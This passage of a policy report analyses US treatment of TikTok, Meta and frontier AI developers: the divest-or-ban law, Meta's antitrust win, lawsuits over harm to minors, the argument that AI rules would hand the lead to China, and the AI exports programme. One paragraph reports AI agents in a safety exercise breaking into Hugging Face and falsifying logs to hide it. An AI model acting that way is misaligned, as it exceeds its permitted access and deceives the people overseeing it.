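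The Court did not decide whether preventing foreign control of the algorithm was a legitimate reason for the law, because it found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this restraint. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote.

TikTok also argued that the law spared other apps that could collect just as much data, and that this cast doubt on the government's stated purpose. The Court answered that a legislature may deal with a problem in stages, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out. The ruling therefore established that Congress could lawfully treat TikTok differently, but it did not establish why Congress had left the other platforms alone.

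### Non-enforcement and the joint venture

Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) reports that TikTok shut down in the United States just before the deadline, then came back so quickly that many users never missed it. Trump had asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. He promised to hold off on enforcing it, and on 20 January, his first day back in office, he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the pause four times, until January 2026, although the statute allowed only one extension.

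The pause also protected American companies. The law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user, so an app store that carried TikTok for 170 million people could in theory have owed $850 billion. Apple and Google restored the app in February 2025, after the Attorney General assured them they would not face penalties.

TikTok signed an agreement in December 2025 to form an American joint venture (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025), and the venture began the following month. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX took 15 percent each (TechRadar, *TikTok is on the hunt for a huge compute capacity upgrade*), and other investors hold the rest. Oracle hosts the algorithm, which the venture planned to retrain and test in the United States on American users' data.

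The venture oversees data protection, algorithm security and content moderation, but ByteDance still runs the parts of the app that earn money, as Jain noted in *Meta's TikTok Threat Just Became Bigger Than Oracle* in November 2026. ByteDance's stake is just under the 20 percent at which the statute treats a company as foreign-controlled. It is harder to see how ByteDance can run advertising and shopping on the app without an operational relationship with the company that runs the rest. But the statute leaves that judgement to the president, and Trump approved the plan in September 2025.

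Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, a long-standing critic of the ban, points out that Americans still use the same app that officials called a security threat. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, he criticised government lawyers for concluding that federal employees could use TikTok again, despite a separate law that bans it from government devices. His objection is strongest on the algorithm, because outsiders cannot easily check how completely the venture has separated it from ByteDance.

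TikTok, a Chinese-owned company, received the most lenient treatment in this dispute relative to the written law. Trump's stated reasons do not fit the protection of a national champion either. He credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, and in March 2024 he had opposed a ban because he said it would double Facebook's business. The final deal did benefit American firms, however, since Oracle and Silver Lake acquired shares in the American business of a successful foreign competitor.

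### Which harms led to which rules

Only TikTok faced the charge that a foreign adversary could control it. Many of the other complaints against it also apply to American platforms.

| Alleged harm | Companies accused | Main American response by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to users' data by a foreign adversary | TikTok | Divest-or-ban law |
| Hidden influence over recommendations by a foreign adversary | TikTok | Divest-or-ban law |
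| Excessive collection or misuse of data | Platforms generally | State privacy laws and individual cases, but no general federal law |
| Addictive design that harms minors | Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap | Lawsuits and state laws, with federal bills unfinished |

The divest-or-ban law is an ownership-based rule, under which whether an app may operate depends on who controls it. Privacy and child-safety laws are conduct-based and limit what any company may do. An ownership-based rule is the natural response to fear of foreign control, but it does much less about the other harms in the table, because a new owner can collect the same data and show children the same endless feed.

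Congress did impose one related rule on American companies in April 2024. It barred data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Without that rule, the Chinese government could have bought much of the data it might have taken from TikTok. But brokers could still sell that data to other buyers.

Federal privacy bills have repeatedly failed. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians feared it would override their state's stronger law. Another attempt failed in 2024. In June 2026 a House panel held a hearing on a Republican draft. Its backers called it an extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft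 Privacy Bill*. Supporters also presented it as an alternative to Europe's regulations, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), so even their comparison with foreign rules was not mainly about China.

The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of care on platforms, requiring them to take reasonable measures against harms to users under 17, such as eating disorders, sexual exploitation and addictive design. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, three months after passing the TikTok law, but it stalled in the House. The Senate vote is some evidence against the theory that hostility to TikTok made lawmakers protective of American platforms, because nearly every senator voted to regulate those platforms too.

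The House passed its own kids' online safety package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, leaving out the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Senate bill's lead sponsor, called the House version "toothless" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*). A Senate committee approved her bill in August, but on 30 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote.

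On 3 November the attorneys general of 45 states and territories urged Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA, which would let states keep stronger laws, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Democrats won both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the current Congress does not pass the bill before the new one meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

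### How Meta used China in its own defence

Meta was citing competition with China to argue against regulation years before Congress acted against TikTok. In April 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. An Associated Press photographer captured his open notes, which included an answer in case senators asked about breaking up Facebook. He was to call American technology companies a key asset and say that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In his testimony he made a similar argument about privacy, supporting special consent for face recognition but warning that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if they could not innovate in such areas.

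In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, Zuckerberg broadened the argument from business to values. He said that six of the world's ten largest internet platforms were Chinese, though almost all had been American a decade earlier, and that China was exporting its own vision of the internet. He also accused TikTok of censoring mentions of the Hong Kong protests, even in the United States. TikTok denied the accusation.

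The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that Meta had paid Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn public opinion against TikTok. The firm placed opinion articles and letters in local newspapers and promoted stories about dangerous teenage trends on the app, some of which had apparently begun on Facebook. In one email, a director at the firm wanted to spread the message that Meta was the current "punching bag" but TikTok was the real threat, as a foreign-owned app popular with teenagers. A Meta spokesman defended the campaign, saying that every platform, including TikTok, should face scrutiny that matched its success.

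This is strong evidence that Meta wanted officials to see it as a national champion and TikTok as a foreign danger, but weak evidence that officials did what Meta wanted. The government had moved against TikTok in August 2020, well before the campaign. Zuckerberg's warning also did not stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from seeking the break-up he had prepared to argue against.

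### TikTok in Meta's monopoly case

In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta for illegally maintaining a monopoly by buying Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp. It asked for an order that could have forced Meta to sell both. The case depended on which apps competed with Meta's. The FTC said Facebook and Instagram belonged to a market for keeping up with friends, in which their only competitors were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta said TikTok and YouTube were competitors too.

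On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* He found that Americans now spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest watching algorithm-selected short videos from strangers, which were TikTok's central feature.

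Experiments on how people switch between apps supported this. When India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians spent over 60 percent more time on Facebook and roughly twice as much time on Instagram as they would have without the ban, according to estimates reported in PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Meta's economists also studied TikTok's brief American shutdown in January 2025. They compared changes in behaviour among American users and similar users elsewhere, and found that many Americans had moved to Meta's apps. ITIF's *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025) explains this method in detail.

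TikTok was decisive in Meta's win over the FTC. Boasberg called the case for including it in the market "overwhelming" and found that, with TikTok included, Meta would hold no monopoly even without counting YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*. Meta's share of time spent on the apps was below 50 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*.

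The divest-or-ban law therefore helped Meta by causing the shutdown that Meta's economists studied, but a permanent ban would have removed the company's most important competitor just before the trial. When the trial began in April 2025, TikTok was available in the United States only because Trump was not enforcing the law. His decision left Meta facing a strong competitor, but it also left the company with a strong defence in court.

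Boasberg ruled for Meta because of competition from TikTok. Relying on a foreign competitor does not make the ruling lenient, because the legal test is whether customers have alternatives, and TikTok would have counted equally if an American company had owned it. In his 2018 notes, Zuckerberg argued that the government should spare an American company because breaking it up would help China, but Boasberg did not have to accept that argument to rule for Meta.

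The timing of the market analysis is more open to dispute. The FTC could seek an order only against a current or imminent violation (Skadden, *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025), so Boasberg examined the market as it stood at trial. An unnamed senior FTC official told reporters that this was a fundamental error because it let Meta escape responsibility for earlier conduct (Gulf News, *Monopoly case*). The FTC appealed in January 2026 and was still pressing the appeal that October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). This suggests that the agency was not trying to protect Meta from Chinese competition, since it could have accepted the defeat.

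Competition from TikTok had a clearer effect on Meta's products. Meta added Reels, its own short-video format, throughout Instagram and Facebook, and Reels became the most used part of both. California has now restricted endless feeds of recommended videos for children, among other features. Chinese competition may therefore have pushed Meta toward a more harmful design without making any regulator more lenient.

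### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Courts and state governments have been much less lenient than Congress toward American platforms. States, school districts and families have brought thousands of suits claiming that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap designed their apps to addict children. The companies deny this and argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from claims based on what users post.

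In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent toward a young woman who blamed their apps for her depression and anxiety. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and both companies have appealed. Before a second Los Angeles trial that autumn, the two teenage plaintiffs settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

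The states have won much larger sums. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly all of them up to about $18 billion over ten years and to limit how teenagers use its apps. Some reports put the maximum nearer $17 billion. About $5 billion of the payment depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. As of November, the deal still needed court approval.

New Mexico stayed out of the deal and won more than $940 million over Meta's failure to protect young users from sexual exploitation. In October a judge there ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion for misleading consumers, mainly about data privacy. Meta said it would appeal both, so it may pay far less.

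TikTok faces suits from at least 27 states. In September 2026 it agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million if most other states accept similar terms. More than 1,000 school districts have also sued the platforms, and one small district in Kentucky settled for $27 million. The plaintiffs make much the same complaint against all four companies, and TikTok's Chinese ownership is not part of it. There is little sign that American ownership has protected Meta in these cases.

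States have also written new rules. In September 2026 California prohibited platforms from offering users under 16 infinite scroll, autoplay or personalised feeds, despite intense lobbying by technology companies, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The ban applies regardless of who owns the platform.

### Whether Congress spared American platforms because of China

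The divest-or-ban law shows that Congress was strict with a foreign firm. Under the three-part test, showing leniency toward domestic firms also requires a benchmark that American platforms failed to meet and evidence that they were spared because of rivalry with China. Existing federal rules are a better benchmark than a law Congress never passed, because legislatures fail to pass most bills. Federal authorities enforced those rules against American platforms. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million over YouTube's violations of children's privacy law. Earlier that year, TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, had paid $5.7 million under the same law. Meta accepted a $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC, which took effect in 2020.

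Free-speech law explains part of the difference in treatment between TikTok and its American competitors. The Supreme Court has recognised that a platform engages in speech when it selects and arranges posts, so a law telling American companies what their feeds may recommend faces a serious constitutional challenge. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited free speech as a reason for holding back the children's bill in 2024. The TikTok law avoided much of that difficulty by regulating ownership.

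The same explanation works less well for privacy. The Court treated protecting users' data as unrelated to the content of speech, and a general privacy law could probably rely on that reasoning. The privacy bills failed largely because Congress could not agree on whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue. Lobbying probably contributed too, but companies would have lobbied against expensive rules even if TikTok had never existed.

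China may still have mattered indirectly. The security debate gave Congress a version of the privacy problem that it could solve by changing one company's owner, which is much easier to agree on than rules for a whole industry. Some lawmakers may also have privately accepted Zuckerberg's warning about Chinese competitors. But the public disputes over these bills were mainly about state powers, lawsuits and free speech, and they began before TikTok became a major competitor. The federal government has not resolved even its older privacy case against Meta. In November 2026 the company was still arguing in court over whether the FTC had authority over the 2020 settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

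## The argument that rules would hand the AI lead to China

In 2018 Meta's chief executive prepared to tell senators that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. American officials and companies now make a similar argument about frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

The dispute sharpened after a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. In one, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, were taking part in a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and several competitors agreed.

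President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had put the point in military terms a year earlier, saying on a podcast that there was "no question that the armies of the future are gonna be drones and robots" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

Companies also make this argument. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing in its submission on the planned AI Action Plan that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with overly burdensome laws. In July 2026, 25 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the companies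 warned that restrictions would hand the field to China.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Leading in AI brings a decisive or lasting advantage.
2. Domestic rules would slow American developers materially.
3. China is close enough, and unwilling enough to slow down, that the delay would cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

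The conclusion requires all four. In his remark, Trump says only that winning matters. He does not say how much a particular rule would shrink the lead or whether the lead is large enough to absorb that loss.

### What a lead would be worth

Sacks expects the AI leader to have the stronger army. Anthropic makes the more political case that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression. But he asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how long it must last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination.

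American leads have so far been temporary, since Chinese developers have typically matched the best American models within months. Such a short lead would be decisive only if the leader could use it quickly. Coming first can also be worth very little. The Soviet Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde, but its passenger service lasted only seven months. The security company Recorded Future (2025) forecast that the spread of AI through each economy, rather than innovation, would very likely decide who benefits most.

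The premise that winning would be decisive is most plausible if AI starts to speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, is beginning across the industry. It is also one of his two main reasons for slowing down, since it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Safety rules would therefore be more valuable under the same conditions that would make winning decisive.

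A country could also lose its lead in model quality and keep a larger advantage in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power is the main American strength, and he estimates the advantage over China at about nine to one. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run roughly nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces. This advantage depends on China remaining short of advanced chips.

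### What rules would cost American developers

Trump said that strongly implemented regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The cost depends heavily on what the rule requires.

Amodei's first proposal is for outside evaluators to work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Close competitors would be unlikely to volunteer for a measure they expected to ruin them. But the largest companies can most easily afford such measures, which is why Sacks called Amodei's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture," meaning rules that would hold back newer competitors.

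A rule that delayed the release of new models would slow American companies' sales but might barely reduce their lead. Chinese developers learn from American models partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives an example in which distillation and similar shortcuts save Chinese developers about six months. If American companies held their models back six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

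Limits on the compute used for research would slow American developers more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, enough on its own to produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, it adds a little over three months. By that rough calculation, a rule that took away half of American developers' compute would set them back about three months, and one that made them divert a tenth of it to safety work would set them back about two weeks. The delays could be longer if AI comes to do most of the research, because slower research would then also delay the AI tools that speed research up.

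Accidents also cause delays. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI, which together delayed the company by weeks to months. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a rule had prevented some of those accidents, it would have caused less delay than it appeared to, and might have saved time overall. However, Parrack does not establish that a steadier pace would have prevented them, and some rules would add paperwork without making accidents less likely.

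These estimates make the premise hard to defend for rules in general. It is reasonable for a severe cap on research but weak for reporting requirements or outside evaluation.

### How far behind China is

Four measurements give a fairly consistent picture, although they cover different things. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index and compares models by public release date. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. It considered two of its nine benchmarks uncontaminated, meaning that the models had not seen the questions in training. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*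 (2026).

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on a general index since 2023 | China seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About eight months behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, including writing attack code | Significantly below the frontier |
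| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country since January 2026 | Open-weight models four months behind on average |

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but its estimate of DeepSeek's lag is close to Epoch AI's average. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also told a House committee that Chinese models lagged by several months or more.

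The comparison of open-weight and closed models is the best reason to suspect that the gap has narrowed. It does not sort models by country, but Chinese developers produce several of the strongest open-weight models, and four months is also the smallest gap in Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) went much further and said Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. The model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. That is one skill, and Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tasks, which matter more for security.

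Public release dates may also make the American lead look shorter than it is. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap.

An American delay of seven months would not necessarily let China close a seven-month gap. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American advances through distillation, cheaper second-hand training data, theft and published ideas. Anthropic has reported large campaigns to extract its models' answers. In February 2026 it reported some 16 million exchanges and attributed about 13 million of them, mostly for coding, to the Chinese company MiniMax. In September it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. These figures are specific, although Anthropic has an interest in them because it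 has long sought tougher measures against distillation.

If Chinese developers depend this much on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, whatever Beijing wanted. But American companies are now trying to cut them off. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has reduced the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If such measures last, the American lead should grow, which would leave more room to slow down. Chinese progress would also depend less on the American pace, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

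### China's own rules

Supporters of the race argument often assume that China regulates AI lightly or will never slow down. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution says in *Chinese AI* that many policy discussions in California, including some with developers' technical staff, rested on that assumption. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the assumption "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

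China regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in effect since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the Chinese public to keep the output in line with "core socialist values." Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

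China's 2023 measures do not cover research and development that a company keeps internal. Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that Chinese regulation had probably delayed public-facing products but was unlikely to impede frontier work. The rules are therefore weak evidence that China would slow the research that worries Washington. They are better evidence that a country can regulate consumer AI strictly and remain competitive.

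Chinese state media rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping China as far behind as possible. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing had an obvious reason to refuse those terms, so its refusal does not show how it would respond to an offer of equal restraint.

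### The talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence." The governments planned the next exchange for November.

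Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

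Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected.

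None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, so an American official could not yet cite them to justify a slowdown. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits.

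The incident channel could still affect American rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. If he is right, Washington cannot make full use of its agreement with Beijing without imposing a new reporting requirement on American developers.

### Weighing the lead against the harm

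Weighing the loss of the lead against the harm a rule prevents requires estimating how much the rule changes the chance of each. Suppose a testing rule would lower the chance of a catastrophic AI accident by two percentage points but add one point to the chance that China takes the lead. Dropping the rule would make sense only if a Chinese lead were more than twice as bad as the accident. Someone who compares Chinese dominance only with the inconvenience of testing assumes that the rule would decide the race and that testing would prevent no harm.

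Nobody has reliable figures for how much harm the rules would prevent or how likely they are to lose America the lead. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is only one executive's forecast, but he has a commercial reason to play such dangers down. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world, without explaining how he knew. If he is right, the rules would prevent little harm, and even a modest chance of losing the lead would outweigh that benefit.

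In the prize-race model described earlier, teams cut safety most when they think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Many Americans have serious reasons to fear a Chinese government with the most powerful AI. But people who make the race argument tend to equate permanent domination with a much milder outcome, in which China's models are a few months ahead but the United States has several times as much computing power.

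### How large a lead is enough

Three positions on slowing down differ mainly in how much of the lead the United States can afford to spend.

Trump and Sacks oppose new rules that would slow AI development while the race lasts. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A sensible case for this view is that benchmarks may miss some Chinese strengths, Beijing's compliance with any agreement would be hard to verify, and a government may find a rule much easier to adopt than to repeal. Sacks also thinks companies can restrain themselves. He wrote that if their unreleased models are frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He pointed out that they could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

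Sacks's answer overlooks competition inside the United States, where a company that slows down alone may lose customers to an American competitor. His objections also largely don't depend on China. Someone who believes that rules would entrench the biggest companies, and that liability already makes them careful, would oppose the same rules even if there were no Chinese developers. When an official gives these reasons alongside the race argument, it is harder to attribute leniency to foreign rivalry.

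Amodei accepts much of the race argument. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. But he writes that this pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes," because Chinese developers would overtake them if they slowed by more than that lead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible and eventually to seek an agreement that includes China.

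Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the measured lead averages only seven months. To gain that time, he would need a larger lead, an agreement with Beijing, or Chinese developers who slowed down because they had less to copy. Parrack and ChinaTalk are more optimistic because they think American compute and Chinese dependence allow the United States to slow down by more than the visible gap.

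Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, replies that no lead will ever seem large enough. On a trip to Washington, she repeatedly heard that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

She attributes this to loosely related fears about China, covering talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. When measurements show that American models are ahead, people can turn to another of these fears. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Some prominent Chinese researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions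 in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Qian's evidence about Washington is anecdotal, but officials' public statements fit it. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead. Trump also says America is ahead, and treats this as a reason not to add new rules. If rules are too dangerous when the lead is short, and the lead is too valuable to risk when it is long, then no measurement of the lead could count in favour of a rule.

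Wanting a wide lead is still reasonable when the measurements are uncertain. An official could answer Qian by stating in advance how large the lead must be before a rule with a given burden becomes acceptable. Without such a threshold, officials can use the race argument against regulation whatever the state of the race.

### Which exemptions the argument supports

Even if all four premises hold, they justify exempting developers only from rules that would shrink the lead. The table applies this test to common kinds of rules.

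| Rule | Likely effect on the American lead | Support for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of models and research | Protects it | None |
| Measures against distillation by foreign rivals | Protects it | None |
| Incident reporting and outside evaluators | Small cost, perhaps offset by fewer accidents | Weak |
| Testing that delays release | Delays sales more than research | Weak while rivals learn from released models |
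| Caps on compute for research | Direct cost | Strongest, especially if the lead is short |
| Protection of children and consumers | Little effect on frontier research | Very weak |

Security is the clearest case where a rule could help protect the American lead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists three ways for China to close the gap: getting more compute, industrial espionage and distillation. Parrack argues that the lead is illusory if China can steal it overnight, and that developers are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. Without a rule, a developer may spend too little on security, because good security is expensive, can slow researchers down, and also benefits the rest of the country, which loses too when a model leaks. Concern about the race is therefore a reason to support a strict security rule.

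Export controls follow the same logic. They restrain Nvidia, an American company with a strong claim to be a national champion, in order to keep China short of chips.

The argument is harder to apply to open-weight models. The companies that signed the July letter fear that restrictions would leave the world using Chinese models. But when an American company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can download them too. Whether an exemption helps the United States depends on whether the race is for users or for capability, and a company can define the race in whichever way suits its product.

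The argument is weakest when used to justify sweeping exemptions. A law that overrode every state AI rule would remove any limits on research, but also protections for children, which have little bearing on the race with China.

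## Where Washington has supported or spared its AI developers

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has helped American AI companies sell abroad and has tried to remove rules that bind them at home. The export help is industrial support. The domestic measures may count as regulatory leniency, although several have not yet changed any rule that developers must follow.

### The American AI Exports Program

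President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Its stated goals, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, were to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries. Trump's order, as quoted by CyberScoop, also aimed to "secure our continued technological dominance."

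The programme promotes complete packages rather than single products. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sought proposals from consortia of companies. Each consortium had to supply hardware, data tools, AI models, security and finished applications. The lead company had to be American and could not have a foreign parent. Americans had to own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owned an AI model in the package, with some flexibility for open-weight models. No member, subcontractor or local partner could come from a "country of concern," a legal category that includes China.

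The Secretary of Commerce decides which packages serve the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number selected. Officials consider security as well as the goals of Trump's order, and aim to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. Applicants had to name their foreign competitors in each market, and a proposal was generally stronger if American backing could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. Rivalry with China therefore influences which companies get support.

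American officials present selected packages to foreign governments and companies on a "menu" and may lobby for them in particular deals. The companies behind them get priority when the government reviews their export licence applications and when they seek referrals for federal finance. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. The Department of Commerce advertises "priority access to federal financing" on its *AI Consortia* web page, but under the formal notice each lending agency keeps its own standards.

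Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export programme by the June 2026 deadline. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as expected and called the programme "a race America has to win" (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). On 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the programme American SI Exports, after Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence."

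The Free Press Journal noted that the list has only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, because several of them lead more than one consortium. In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) describes a second route for companies that want help with a single foreign deal and do not offer a full package. This route is due to open on 30 November.

In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The government would gain little from supporting such deals, but that is a problem of value for money, not leniency.

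### Who uses the term "national champion"

The day before the selection, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions," including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

The exports programme uses the term "national champion" in almost the opposite sense. Its "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company that supplies the largest share of the hardware, or the AI models, in a package for its own country. The Secretary of Commerce can allow this in exceptional cases. A French company could qualify in a package for France, for example, but OpenAI could not qualify in any package because it is American.

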